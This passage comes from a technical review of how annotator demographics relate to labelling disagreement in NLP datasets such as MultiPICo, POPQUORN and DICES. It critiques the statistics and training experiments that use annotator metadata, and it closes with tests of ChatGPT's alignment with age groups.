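Casola and colleagues conclude that age and student status polarize annotators most, because the excess for each is above 10% in most languages (seven of nine). But the excess is also above 10% in five of nine languages for gender and five of seven for ethnicity, so the ranking isn't firm. Students also tend to be young, so age and student status may partly reflect the same difference.

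They report no test of how often chance would produce gaps of this size. With only 24 Italian annotators, a few people with unusual labeling habits could create a gap between generations. One could check this by shuffling the recorded ages among the 24 people many times, keeping each person's labels together, and counting how often the shuffled data show a gap at least as large.

The consistency across languages is better evidence, because each language has its own annotators. Generation and gender each score above random in eight of the nine languages. If the real and random scores were equally likely to be higher, this would happen about 2% of the time for each. MultiPICo therefore gives fairly good evidence that men and women, and younger and older people, perceive irony slightly differently, but much weaker evidence for a difference in any one language.

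Balestrucci and colleagues had six new annotators mark the rhetorical figures in 200 of the Italian replies, which the original annotators had mostly called ironic. The annotators were volunteers trained in linguistics, three men and three women, with two from each of three generations. Grouping them by generation gave a score of 0.191, compared with 0.146 for random groupings, while grouping them by gender gave 0.124, compared with 0.132 for random groupings.

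The generation result is consistent with MultiPICo, but six annotators are too few to establish it. Six people can be divided into three pairs in only 15 ways, so even if pairing them by generation gave the highest score, a random pairing would match it one time in 15, or about 7%. The study would need more annotators, because adding replies wouldn't change that probability.

### Irony and nationality

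Casola and colleagues also used MultiPICo's pairing of texts and annotators by country. For each country, they took the replies that most annotators from that country called ironic. They divided the annotators into people from that country and everyone else, and averaged the P-index for each variety of the language.

Indian annotators scored 0.50 on Indian replies, the highest value for any pairing, and between 0.35 and 0.39 on the other varieties of English. Casola and colleagues take this as a sign that irony in Indian texts divides Indians from others. But Indian replies also scored 0.42 to 0.46 with Irish, British and Australian annotators, and 0.32 with Americans, so they may instead be more contested whoever reads them.

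German is their clearest example, but only annotators from Germany scored clearly higher on replies from their own country. They scored 0.27 on those, 0.23 on Swiss replies and 0.19 on Austrian ones. Austrian annotators scored 0.29 on Austrian replies and 0.28 on replies from Germany, slightly higher than the German annotators did. Swiss annotators scored 0.01 higher on Austrian replies than on Swiss ones.

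Casola and colleagues give no random baseline for these figures, and the groups are very small. An English reply has fewer than five labels on average, from annotators of five nationalities, so "most Indian annotators" often means one person. If one Indian annotator calls a reply ironic and four others split evenly, P is 0.48.

Where Casola and colleagues do give a baseline, nationality adds little in English (an overall score of 0.26 against 0.25) or German (0.21 against 0.20). The excess is larger in French and Portuguese, at 0.03, but the researchers see no clear tie in those languages between annotators and texts from the same country. They could not test nationality in Arabic, where they had dropped the recruitment condition, or in Italian, Dutch and Hindi, which have one variety each.

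### Comparing group averages

Prabhakaran and colleagues asked instead how well the majority label represents each group. They used a sentiment dataset in which 1,481 people judged 14,071 texts, and reduced the five-point ratings to positive or negative. For each annotator, they calculated Cohen's kappa between that person's labels and the majority labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce.

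White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38. Neither these differences nor the one between men and women were significant.

The evidence for the racial gap is not very strong. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran separate tests for race, gender and politics, and the overall p-value of 0.02 for race would rise to about 0.07 after a standard correction for testing three attributes. The degrees of freedom they report also imply about 2,390 annotators, far more than the dataset has. If some people were counted more than once, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

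In the offensiveness part of POPQUORN, 262 people gave 13,036 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Pei and Jurgens used a regression to estimate how each demographic attribute shifted the rating of the same comment. Compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points higher, White annotators 0.10 lower and Hispanic annotators 0.41 lower. People aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. The 0.02-point difference between women and men was not significant, and neither was the effect of education.

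The regression accounts for some comments being more offensive than others but not for some annotators being harsher than others. Each annotator rated 50 comments, and the regression treats those ratings as independent evidence about the annotator's group. If differences in harshness between annotators accounted for a tenth of the remaining variation, the true standard errors would be about 2.4 times those reported. The difference between Black and Asian annotators would then no longer be significant, but the difference for annotators in their early sixties would still be significant.

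Black annotators in POPQUORN also rated the same emails as more polite than other groups did. If higher numbers meant more offensive on one scale and more polite on the other, a habit of choosing higher numbers could produce both findings without any difference in how the groups perceive offence or politeness.

Pei and Jurgens also compare POPQUORN's ratings with the scores that the comments had received in an earlier dataset. White annotators' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian annotators' averages at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the earlier annotators were probably White, but the gap could also come from the number of ratings in each average. In a sample that mirrors the US population, a comment with nine ratings might have six from White annotators and one from a Black annotator, and an average of six is much less noisy than a single rating.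 Given how little POPQUORN's annotators agreed in general, that difference alone would lower a correlation of 0.66 to roughly 0.42.

Pei and Jurgens also found differences between groups on a reading-comprehension task, which has correct answers, so differences between groups do not always reflect differences in perspective. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than those who had only finished high school, and Black annotators scored 0.09 lower than Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens connect these gaps to unequal education in the United States. Part of the gaps may also reflect how people marked their answers, because many annotators who found the right passage lost points by highlighting too much of it.

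Cercas Curry and colleagues had comments from three platforms, which let them compare the effect of the annotator with the effect of the source. For P1SCO they fitted a separate mixed-effects model to each of the ten social dimensions and to "other" and "none". Each model included the annotator's demographics, politics and personality as well as the platform. Platform had the strongest effect. Gender, age and education had modest ones. (They describe the models as logistic, but the function they name fits linear models, so the coefficients are changes in probability.)

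Men chose an average of 1.83 labels per comment and women 1.70, and they also favoured different labels. Both differences are highly statistically significant, but with about 50,000 labels even slight differences would be. The association between gender and choice of label is weak, with a Cramér's V of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

The figures from Cercas Curry and colleagues only partly support their further conclusion that people within a demographic group agree more with one another than the annotators do overall. For "support" on Reddit, kappa was 0.55 overall, 0.59 among women and 0.50 among men. A shared outlook might explain the women's higher agreement, but the men agreed less with one another than the annotators did overall.

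In 2022 Laura Biester and colleagues compared men's and women's labels in four benchmark datasets and found few significant differences. The tasks included judging emotion and logical inference.

### Differences that averages hide

Two groups can give the same average rating and still disagree about particular texts. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, the differences cancel out when a researcher pools the labels across comments. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) demonstrate this with simulated ratings in *Are we chasing ghosts?* and argue that researchers should measure polarization text by text. POPQUORN's null result for gender therefore shows that men and women were about equally severe overall, but they may have objected to different comments.

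Measuring each text separately requires more labels than most datasets have. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measured how prominent the second peak in a text's ratings is relative to the highest, with 0 meaning that there is only one peak. They applied this to two datasets on toxicity and hate speech, with five or six labels per comment. For some comments, every possible group of three or more annotators remained divided, so no attribute, recorded or unrecorded, could account for all the disagreement among their annotators.

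They found no such cases in DICES, where 70 to 123 people rated each conversation, even after cutting that number to as few as five. This suggests that the number of labels isn't the whole explanation. Raters also disagreed less about the DICES conversations.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that about 20 annotators per text are enough, because adding more made their measurements only slightly steadier. MultiPICo has five per text. They based the estimate mainly on DICES, the only data they had with that many labels per text.

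They then measured how much more or less divided each demographic group was than random groups of the same size. Scores range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no difference. For DICES, they used the raters' answers about racial and other bias. In the smaller set, only Black raters (−0.04) and Asian raters (0.07) differed significantly. In the larger set, ethnicity again had the largest scores, including −0.13 for Latino raters and 0.09 for Black raters. The effects of gender (0.03 for men and −0.03 for women) and age were smaller.

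These scores are hard to interpret beyond their size. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret a positive score as a sign that a group disagrees with the others, but under their printed formula it means that the group is more divided internally than random groups. The scores for Black raters also have opposite signs in the two sets. The larger set includes raters from both India and the United States, so ethnicity there is partly a proxy for country.

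Their significance test is also lenient. It compares a group's score with the average of the random scores, so drawing more random groups makes any gap look more significant. It would be better to count how many random scores are as extreme as the group's, but they say this took too much computing.

The paper concludes that ethnicity and gender are consistent sources of polarization. The evidence is stronger for ethnicity, which had significant results in three of the four datasets. Gender had significant results in two, the larger DICES set and the hate-speech data. The highest score, 0.53 for transgender annotators in the toxicity data, is based on only 31 labels.

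All these analyses examine one attribute at a time, so they could miss a difference that appears only in a combination of attributes, for example among older Black women. Multilevel models can estimate such differences by using data from larger groups to inform the estimates for small ones. In 2024, Christopher Homan and colleagues applied these models to safety ratings of chatbot conversations and found that race and gender interacted, most strongly among South Asian and East Asian women.

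### How much of the variation demographics explain

A real difference between groups can explain very little of the variation between individual annotators. In the earlier example, 65% of younger annotators and 55% of older ones called a reply ironic. If the groups are the same size, 60% of all annotators said yes, so the variance of the answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group's average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the difference between groups contributes 0.05² = 0.0025. Age therefore explains about 1% of the variance, and the rest is disagreement among people in the same age group.

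Prabhakaran and colleagues found that White and Black annotators differed by 0.05 in their average agreement with the majority, but the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26. The published test statistic implies that race explains between 0.3% and 0.5% of the variance in agreement. If the scores are normally distributed, there is about a 55% chance that a randomly chosen White annotator agrees with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator does. About a third of all the annotators had very low agreement with the majority.

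Combining annotators' demographic, social and behavioural attributes explains more of the variance in labels, but still less than 10% in the range of subjective datasets that Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier examined in a 2024 paper.

Some of the remaining variance comes from lapses of attention or from the texts themselves, so no attribute could explain it. These percentages therefore somewhat understate how much demographics contribute to the disagreement that reflects people's lasting views. They still suggest that an attribute will predict one person's label poorly, which training experiments can test directly.

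A demographic trait that explains little of the variance in labels can still affect a dataset, because when annotators are almost evenly split on an item, its aggregated label depends on whom the dataset makers hired. Suppose 55% of younger people and 45% of older people would call a reply ironic. Age explains only 1% of the variance, yet the majority vote would be "ironic" in a large pool of younger annotators and "not ironic" in a large pool of older ones.

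### What causes the differences

None of these studies can show that age, race or gender causes people to label differently. Researchers can't assign an age to an annotator, and people who differ in one attribute usually differ in others. Older annotators on a platform may use Reddit less than younger ones, have more time for each comment or have different reasons for doing the work. Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people rated comments as more offensive because they are less used to how people write on Reddit. If so, a 65-year-old who uses Reddit heavily might rate comments the way a 30-year-old does.

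A regression can control only for attributes that the dataset records. MultiPICo does not record how much its annotators use social media, so researchers cannot use it to separate the effect of familiarity with social media from that of age. Part of any gap between Black and White annotators could also come from who signs up, because Black annotators on Prolific may differ from other Black Americans in ways that White annotators there do not differ from other White Americans.

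Experiments can settle some narrower questions. Assigning texts at random ensures that a gap between groups doesn't arise because one group received harsher comments. Researchers could also reveal a comment's author to some annotators and hide it from others, to test whether this information changes the gap. The groups would still differ in other ways.

How much the cause of a group difference matters depends on how the finding will be used. If older annotators see less irony in a corpus, an auditor has reason to worry about an annotator pool with hardly any older people, whatever the explanation. But a developer who wants to correct for this difference on a new platform, or for readers ten years from now, needs to know whether it comes from age itself, generation or time spent online.

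## Training experiments on whether metadata help predict an annotator's labels

Researchers test whether metadata help predict a person's label by training a model with and without the metadata and comparing its errors on held-out labels. Much of the apparent conflict between their results arises because some models had already learned from other labels by the same people and others had not.

### Describing an annotator to a model

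A model that reads only the text of the train reply must predict the same label for every annotator, although A1 called the reply ironic and A4 did not. To predict different labels for the two, it needs information about the annotator.

Researchers can put an annotator's demographics before the text to be labelled. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a model to predict how toxic American readers would find a comment. They began each input with a few sentences about the reader, for example that she was a white woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree. A language model has already been trained on much text about such people, so it starts with associations that may be accurate or stereotypical.

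Another method represents the annotator by a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts to reduce the model's errors. All women may share one vector for "woman", or each annotator ID may have its own. The vector for A4 holds no information about A4 until the model has trained on some of A4's labels. Some researchers give every annotator a separate final layer, the part of the model that turns its representation of a text into a label.

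A model can also receive examples of the annotator's past labels. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a language model texts that an annotator had already labelled, with those labels, and asked it to predict the annotator's label for a new text. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) combined these methods in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, where the input contained an annotator's earlier ratings, survey answers and demographic description, followed by the new text.

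### Known annotators and new ones

Before training, researchers set aside some labels for testing, and they can split the data by text or by person. An instance split sets aside texts, so A4's label for the train reply might be in the test set while two hundred of A4's other labels are in the training set. The test then measures how well the model predicts new labels from people whose other labels it was trained on.

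An annotator split holds out all the labels from some annotators. If A4 is held out, the model may train on A1's and A2's labels for the train reply but on none of A4's. It then has to predict A4's label from the text and A4's answers on a form. A developer faces the same task when using demographics to predict the reactions of users who have never labelled anything.

A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second. If A4 is the only person over fifty in the pool, "over fifty" identifies only A4 in an instance split, so the model can use it to learn A4's habits without learning anything about older people.

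### Attributes that work as an ID

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) ran both tests on the same data. It combined five datasets with a total of 21,632 texts, 2,614 annotators and 147,297 labels. All the annotators were in the United States, and every dataset recorded their age, gender, race and education.

| Task | Texts | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 |
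| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (smaller DICES set) | 350 | 104 | 36,050 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 |

They trained Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model with eight billion parameters, to predict the label a particular annotator gave. They compared four input formats: the text alone, the text with the annotator's four attributes, the text with the annotator's ID, and the text with both. Because random choices in training affect the result, they trained each version 30 times and averaged the scores.

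They measured performance with macro-average F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the model was right when it chose that label with how many of the label's real occurrences it found. The macro-average gives all labels equal weight, so a model that always chose the most common rating on a five-point scale would score poorly, because its F1 on the other four would be zero.

On the instance split, adding the attributes improved the scores on all five tasks. Adding the ID instead improved them much more, and adding both was about as good as the ID alone. (Prompting the model without training gave lower scores on most tasks.) On the annotator split, neither attributes nor IDs made a noticeable difference. An unfamiliar ID can't help, since it is an arbitrary number, but one would expect a person's age, gender, race and education to help somewhat.

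To find out why the attributes had helped with known annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators who had a unique combination of the four attributes with those who had the most common combinations. Predictions improved most for the unique annotators. They did not improve consistently or substantially for the common combinations, even though the model had labels from several people with each one. If the model had learned how people of a certain age, gender, race and education judge offensiveness, its predictions for those annotators should have improved too. The attributes seem to have worked mainly as a substitute for the annotator's ID. Detailed profiles are also a privacy risk because they can identify individual annotators.

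Attributes may still carry information about new people despite this result. An attribute can improve a model's probabilities without changing its guesses, as in the earlier example of younger and older annotators, and F1 measures only the guesses. The pools are also small. The offensiveness data have 262 annotators, so the model had few examples of most combinations of age, race, gender and education. The experiment does show that any benefit for new annotators was too small to matter in datasets of this size.

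Orlikowski and colleagues also checked whether the models could reproduce the spread of ratings on each text. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. The models with IDs came closer than the others on the texts that divided annotators most. A smaller experiment with Mistral 7B, a model from another company, gave the same pattern.

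### The ecological fallacy

The argument behind this work comes from an earlier experiment. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) warned against inferring an individual's views from their group's average. White annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but it doesn't follow that a particular white annotator will.

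Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group membership improves predictions of individual annotators' labels, using toxicity ratings that Deepak Kumar and colleagues had collected in 2021. Their sample contained 111,780 labels from 5,002 Americans on 22,360 comments. The basic model was RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model than Llama 3, with a separate final layer for each annotator. They then added a layer for each demographic group, so all women, for example, shared one.

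An extra layer might help just by making the model larger, so they trained a third version that assigned annotators to groups at random but kept the group sizes. Macro F1 for men was 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with the real groups and 67.6 with the random ones. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences for gender, age, education or sexual orientation was statistically significant. Some small groups seemed to gain several points, but their scores also varied by several points between runs.

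The basic model already had labels from each annotator, so this experiment tests whether adding an annotator's demographic group improves on predictions made from their own labels. It can't show whether the group would help predict the labels of an annotator the model has no labels from. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that group averages can be useful as a starting estimate. They also note that they tested only one attribute at a time and might have missed the effects of combinations.

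Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, also object that the annotators had given too few labels to train thousands of separate layers. The average annotator had labelled about 22 comments, of which only about 17 were available for training at a time. The criticism is fair, since a model that can barely learn individual habits may also fail to benefit from group information. But it does not apply to the 2025 experiment, where all annotators shared the same layers and the model received four attributes at once. That experiment still showed no useful gain for new annotators.

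### Predicting irony in MultiPICo

MultiPICo was one of four datasets in the 2025 competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organised. The table shows the share of individual annotators' labels in MultiPICo that systems got wrong. It omits a team that tested ways of combining several answers from a language model and had an error of 0.414.

| System | Information about annotators | Error |
|---|---|---|
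| Opt-ICL | Past labels, demographics | 0.289 |
| DeMeVa | Past labels | 0.300 |
| McMaster | Demographics | 0.311 |
| Always the most frequent label | None | 0.316 |
| twinhter | Annotator identity, demographics | 0.319 |
| LPI-RIT | ID, demographics | 0.324 |
| NLP-ResTeam | ID, demographics, labelling style | 0.326 |

The most frequent label is "not ironic". The winner made 27 fewer errors per thousand labels than a system that always predicts this label, and no other team did significantly better than that system.

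Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that MultiPICo was difficult because it has so many annotators. That can't be the whole explanation, because the competition's sarcasm dataset has more (872 to MultiPICo's 506), and the winner's error on it was 0.156, compared with 0.239 for predicting the most frequent label. The sarcasm task used a six-point scale and gave partial credit for near misses, which may have left more room for improvement.

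In the competition's soft-label task, a team that used no annotator information tied statistically for first place on MultiPICo. Its predictions had an average Manhattan distance of 0.428 from the annotators' actual label distributions, compared with 0.422 for Opt-ICL and 0.518 for a system that always predicted the most frequent distribution. A developer who only wants to predict how divided readers will be may therefore not need information about them.

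Several teams removed parts of their systems to see which mattered, and reached different conclusions about demographics. The Opt-ICL team found that examples of past labels produced large gains on every dataset and that demographics made almost no difference. The McMaster team, which trained a version of RoBERTa, found that demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity, improved its predictions. NLP-ResTeam often got better results by describing an annotator's labelling style than by using demographics, but the best choice depended on the evaluation measure.

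Sawkar and Shetty (2025), in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025*, report that adding annotator demographics to an existing system, along with changes to the training objective, helped it capture disagreement. The modified system still made more errors on MultiPICo than a baseline that always answers "not ironic".

The results probably conflict in part because the models had different inputs besides demographics. The McMaster system relied on demographics instead of annotators' past labels, so demographics could improve its predictions more.

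The competition can't show whether nationality and ethnicity would help predict new annotators' labels, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. In a pool as small as MultiPICo's, a combination of nationality, ethnicity, gender and age group often matches only a few people, and sometimes only one. The McMaster gains might reflect real national differences in perceiving irony, or the model might have used the attributes to recognise individuals. Recognising individuals might also explain the twinhter team's finding that annotator metadata helped more in datasets with few annotators, since two of the four datasets have only four annotators, and a few attributes are enough to tell four people apart.

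### Experiments in which demographics helped

The strongest evidence for demographics comes from Fleisig and colleagues. They used the full toxicity dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues sampled in 2023, in which annotators rated comments from 0 to 4. The dataset includes the annotators' demographics and their answers to a survey about their experiences and opinions, such as which websites they use and whether they think toxic comments are a problem. The table shows how far the model's predictions were from individual ratings on average.

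| Information added to the comment | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.85 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Demographics reduced the error by 10%, and demographics with survey answers reduced it by 22%. The error also fell, from 0.89 to 0.73, for annotators in the group that a comment targeted. Annotator IDs made the predictions slightly worse, which is the opposite of what Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2025.

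The IDs probably failed more because of the model than because of the annotators. Each person had rated only about 20 comments, so the model had little chance to learn what thousands of arbitrary IDs meant. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their model makes poor use of information that isn't ordinary language. They point to jury learning, a system by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues that predicts individual ratings and has a component designed for IDs. It reached an error of 0.61 on the same dataset with demographics and IDs, compared with 0.80 for Fleisig and colleagues' model.

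The gains from demographics could again come from the model recognising individual annotators. Fleisig and colleagues held out comments rather than annotators for testing, so nearly everyone in the test set also had labels in the training set. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one person, so a full set of answers was almost equivalent to an annotator ID.

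But another of their results is hard to explain this way. A model given only the annotator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem also had an error of 0.79. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of answers, but some combinations were so much more common than others that the typical annotator must have shared theirs with several hundred others. The model couldn't have identified individuals from these answers, so it must have learned something about groups. Not all of this was demographic, since the most useful single item was the opinion about toxic posts.

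These figures need some caution because Fleisig and colleagues report one result for each version of the model and no range over repeated training. A model that received only the annotator's gender had an error of 1.0, compared with 0.88 for the comment alone. An uninformative attribute shouldn't raise the error that much. If chance or the training settings can shift the error by 0.12, a gain of 0.09 is less convincing.

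Zhang and Çöltekin also found gains, with a method they call Socio-Contrastive Learning. They turn each annotator's attributes into a vector. As the model learns to predict labels, it also moves the vectors of people who gave the same text the same label closer together and moves those of people who disagreed further apart. On hate speech the method reached an F1 of 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model that used only the text. On toxicity the scores were 0.645 and 0.486.

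Most of the difference on hate speech disappears when the text-only model is better. The figures above come from models that used the sentence encoder Sentence-BERT. When Zhang and Çöltekin used BERT instead, the text-only model scored 0.698 on hate speech and their model scored 0.708. With RoBERTa, the scores were 0.702 and 0.710, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. More of the gain on toxicity remained, at 0.036 with BERT and 0.032 with RoBERTa. The text-only model was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on majority labels but tested on individual ones.

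Zhang and Çöltekin also split their data by text. Their reported annotator counts imply that 2,262 of the 2,263 people in the hate-speech test set were also in the training set. In the toxicity data, about a third of the test annotators were not in the training set, but the published scores combine them with the others. Scoring them separately would help check whether the gains extend to new annotators.

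They also examined which annotators had similar vectors. In the hate-speech data, 63% of an annotator's nearest neighbours had the same level of education, compared with 24% by chance. But the model computed the vectors from the attributes, so people with similar attributes would tend to have similar vectors anyway, which weakens this evidence. Jaggi and colleagues also used learned annotator vectors, but couldn't separate them by demographic group with a simple dividing line, and one version had little or no power to predict annotators' demographics.

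In *Demographic Features for Annotation-Aware Classification*, Tahaei and Bergler (2025) report that demographic features also improved predictions over standard models on a dataset about sexism. The improvement was largest for texts on which annotators disagreed.

Information that people volunteer about themselves may be an alternative to demographic forms. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) predicted how Reddit users would judge people who described their conflicts on r/AmItheAsshole. They gave a model other comments by the same user, sorted by whether they revealed demographics, experiences, attitudes or relationships. Selecting comments of particular types worked less well than drawing on all of them. With five comments on similar situations, the model was right 71.4% of the time, compared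 with 67.1% for five random comments. But about 70% of all verdicts found the poster not at fault, so always giving that verdict would have been nearly as accurate.

### Why the results conflict

In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) examined the disagreement directly. They randomly split the Measuring Hate Speech corpus into training and test sets 1,400 times, with no comments or annotators shared between the two sets. For each split, they trained a simple classifier with and without demographics and compared the AUC. With two labels, AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen "hateful" label higher than a randomly chosen "not hateful" one, so random guessing gets 50%. Unlike F1, AUC can rise when the model's probabilities improve, even if none of its predicted labels change.

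Demographics helped more when the annotators in the training data agreed with one another. The correlation between disagreement in training and the gain from demographics was −0.32 when the labels included "unclear" and −0.89 when Cai and Zafarani removed that option. Gains also tended to be larger with more training comments (correlations of 0.24 and 0.70, respectively). Disagreement in the test data correlated with larger gains only when "unclear" was an option (0.26, compared with 0.01 without it). Having the test set's demographic combinations in the training data helped slightly.

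A plausible explanation is that group patterns are easier to learn from consistent training labels, and that when annotators disagree about a test comment, there is more variation in the labels for those patterns to explain. Cai and Zafarani caution that the findings are correlational and that the conditions overlap.

In their example of a favourable division, adding demographics raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0. Shuffling the demographics among the annotators lowered it to 64.5, so the gain depended on matching each annotator with their own attributes. Because the test annotators did not appear in the training data, this is some of the best evidence that demographics contain a little information about new annotators. But on the same division, a different model reached 78.0 from the text alone, and demographics raised that by only 0.2. In an unfavourable division, demographics made no difference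 with either model.

Cai and Zafarani then compared larger models on two datasets. They tested on new annotators for Measuring Hate Speech, but POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings had too few annotators for this, so there they tested on new comments rated by known annotators. The table shows how many AUC points the demographics added.

| Model and method | Measuring Hate Speech, new annotators | POPQUORN, known annotators |
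|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, attributes in words | +0.60 | +7.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, attributes in words | +0.49 | +2.43 |
| BERTweet, attributes as vectors | +0.15 | +2.39 |
| ToxDect-RoBERTa, attributes as vectors | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| BERTweet, selective correction | +0.32 | +4.16 |
| ToxDect-RoBERTa, selective correction | +0.16 | +2.27 |

Five of the six methods gained far more on POPQUORN. Cai and Zafarani attribute this to the data, since POPQUORN has few comments and its makers chose many that divide annotators. But the model was also trained on labels from the annotators it was tested on. In 2025, Orlikowski and colleagues used the same offensiveness ratings to test a model on new annotators and found a negligible gain. Their model and measure were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of the gain on POPQUORN came from identifying individual annotators.

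A large improvement from metadata can mean that the model made poor use of the text. The largest gain in the table raised Qwen's AUC from 61.4 to 69.0, which is still below the 71.6 that BERTweet reached without demographics.

The last two rows of the table show a method that Cai and Zafarani designed to use demographics only where they might help. They first train a text-only model, whose raw scores for the possible labels are z. They then train a demographic correction r and add it according to

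final scores = z + αr, with α = σ((u − τ)/T).

Here u is the text-only model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its prediction, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. α is close to 0 when u is well below the threshold τ, so demographics hardly matter, and rises close to 1 when u is well above τ, so the full correction applies. T controls how gradual the change is. The correction helped most on contested comments and sometimes did harm where all annotators had agreed.

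Cai and Zafarani also tested whether the correction could tell apart two people who had labelled the same comment differently. They counted how often the model gave a higher probability of "hateful" to the person who had chosen that label. It did so more often with real demographics than with shuffled ones. Since both people read the same comment, the difference can't come from the text.

These experiments are consistent with a small demographic signal, mainly on contested texts. They give little reason to expect that a person's age, gender, race and education can be used to predict how that person will label a particular text. To show that they can, a study would need to test on new annotators, compare against a strong text-only model, and include a control with shuffled attributes. None of the studies that report large gains does all three.

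### Which annotators are hardest to predict

If past labels are more useful than demographics, models might work best for the people who have given the most labels. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 algorithms on 46 English-language datasets. The algorithms used only the texts and annotators' labels, not demographics. The datasets did not include MultiPICo because each of its items consists of two texts.

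Lowmanstone and colleagues calculated how much each annotator disagreed with the others. For each text an annotator had labelled, they took the share of the other annotators who had chosen a different label, then averaged these shares. On the train reply, A4's score would be 0.75, because three of the four others disagreed with A4, and A1's would be 0.5. The researchers also calculated the share of a dataset's texts that each annotator had not labelled.

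Labels from annotators who disagreed more with others were harder to predict. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the error by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). The error is the squared distance between the predicted and actual labels, scaled to a maximum of 1. For yes-or-no guesses, an increase of 0.025 means 2.5 more mistakes per hundred labels. The result held when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out any one of the six families of algorithms.

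Labels from annotators who had labelled fewer texts were not significantly harder to predict, with an increase in error of 0.001 (interval −0.001 to 0.003). Every annotator had at least one label in the training data, so this result doesn't show that a model needs no labels from a person. The analysis also compares different people, so, as Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show what would happen if a particular annotator withheld half of their labels.

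Some of the difficulty of predicting dissenters' labels is unavoidable, because a person who clicks at random will often disagree with others and no algorithm can predict random clicks. However, someone with an unusual but consistent sense of what is offensive gets a similar disagreement score, and a better algorithm might learn that person's view. The analysis does not separate these two kinds of annotator, but its results still mean that a model built to preserve individual perspectives can have a low average error while doing worst for the people whose labels a majority vote would have discarded. Developers can check for this by reporting the error separately for annotators who often disagree with the majority, which requires annotator IDs but no demographics.

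## Tests of language models against the judgments of demographic groups

Developers often ask an existing language model to label text instead of training a model on annotators' labels. They give it the train reply, ask whether the reply is ironic, and use the answer as a label. Researchers can use annotator metadata to check such answers in two ways. They can test the model's positionality by telling it nothing about the annotator and seeing which group's labels it matches best. They can also use sociodemographic prompting, in which they begin the prompt with a description such as "You are a woman over fifty" and see whether the answers move closer to the labels of women over fifty.

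A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. It may match young readers' judgments more closely by default but still match older readers' judgments well when the prompt names that group. Or it may match all groups about equally until the prompt names one, and then shift its answers away from that group's judgments.

### ChatGPT and younger annotators

Casola and colleagues ran both tests on MultiPICo in 2024. For the first, they had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) label the replies without any information about the annotators. They then correlated its labels with each group's average label, following a method that Sebastin Santy and colleagues had published in 2023. They classed annotators under 42 as "younger".

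| Language | Correlation with younger annotators | Correlation with older annotators | Number of older annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.398 | 0.364 | 5 |
| Dutch | 0.172 | 0.045 | 4 |
| English | 0.272 | 0.219 | 25 |
| French | 0.324 | 0.260 | 9 |
| German | 0.377 | 0.332 | 12 |
| Hindi | 0.252 | 0.263 | 3 |
| Italian | 0.415 | 0.380 | 1 |
| Spanish | 0.317 | 0.190 | 19 |

Casola and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT tends to align with young annotators in all these languages, although the Hindi figures show the opposite. They connect the result to OpenAI's report that three quarters of the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, a related model, were under 35.

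A simpler explanation is the difference in group size. As with POPQUORN's White and Black annotators, averages over more labels are less noisy, so a model will correlate more strongly with the larger group even if it fits both equally well. A Spanish reply has about 4.3 labels from younger annotators and 0.8 from older ones. If any two annotators' labels for the same reply correlated at 0.2 and ChatGPT fitted both age groups equally well, its correlation of 0.317 with the younger group would imply one of about 0.21 with the older group, close to the actual 0.190. The same calculation for English gives 0.22, which is what Casola and colleagues found.

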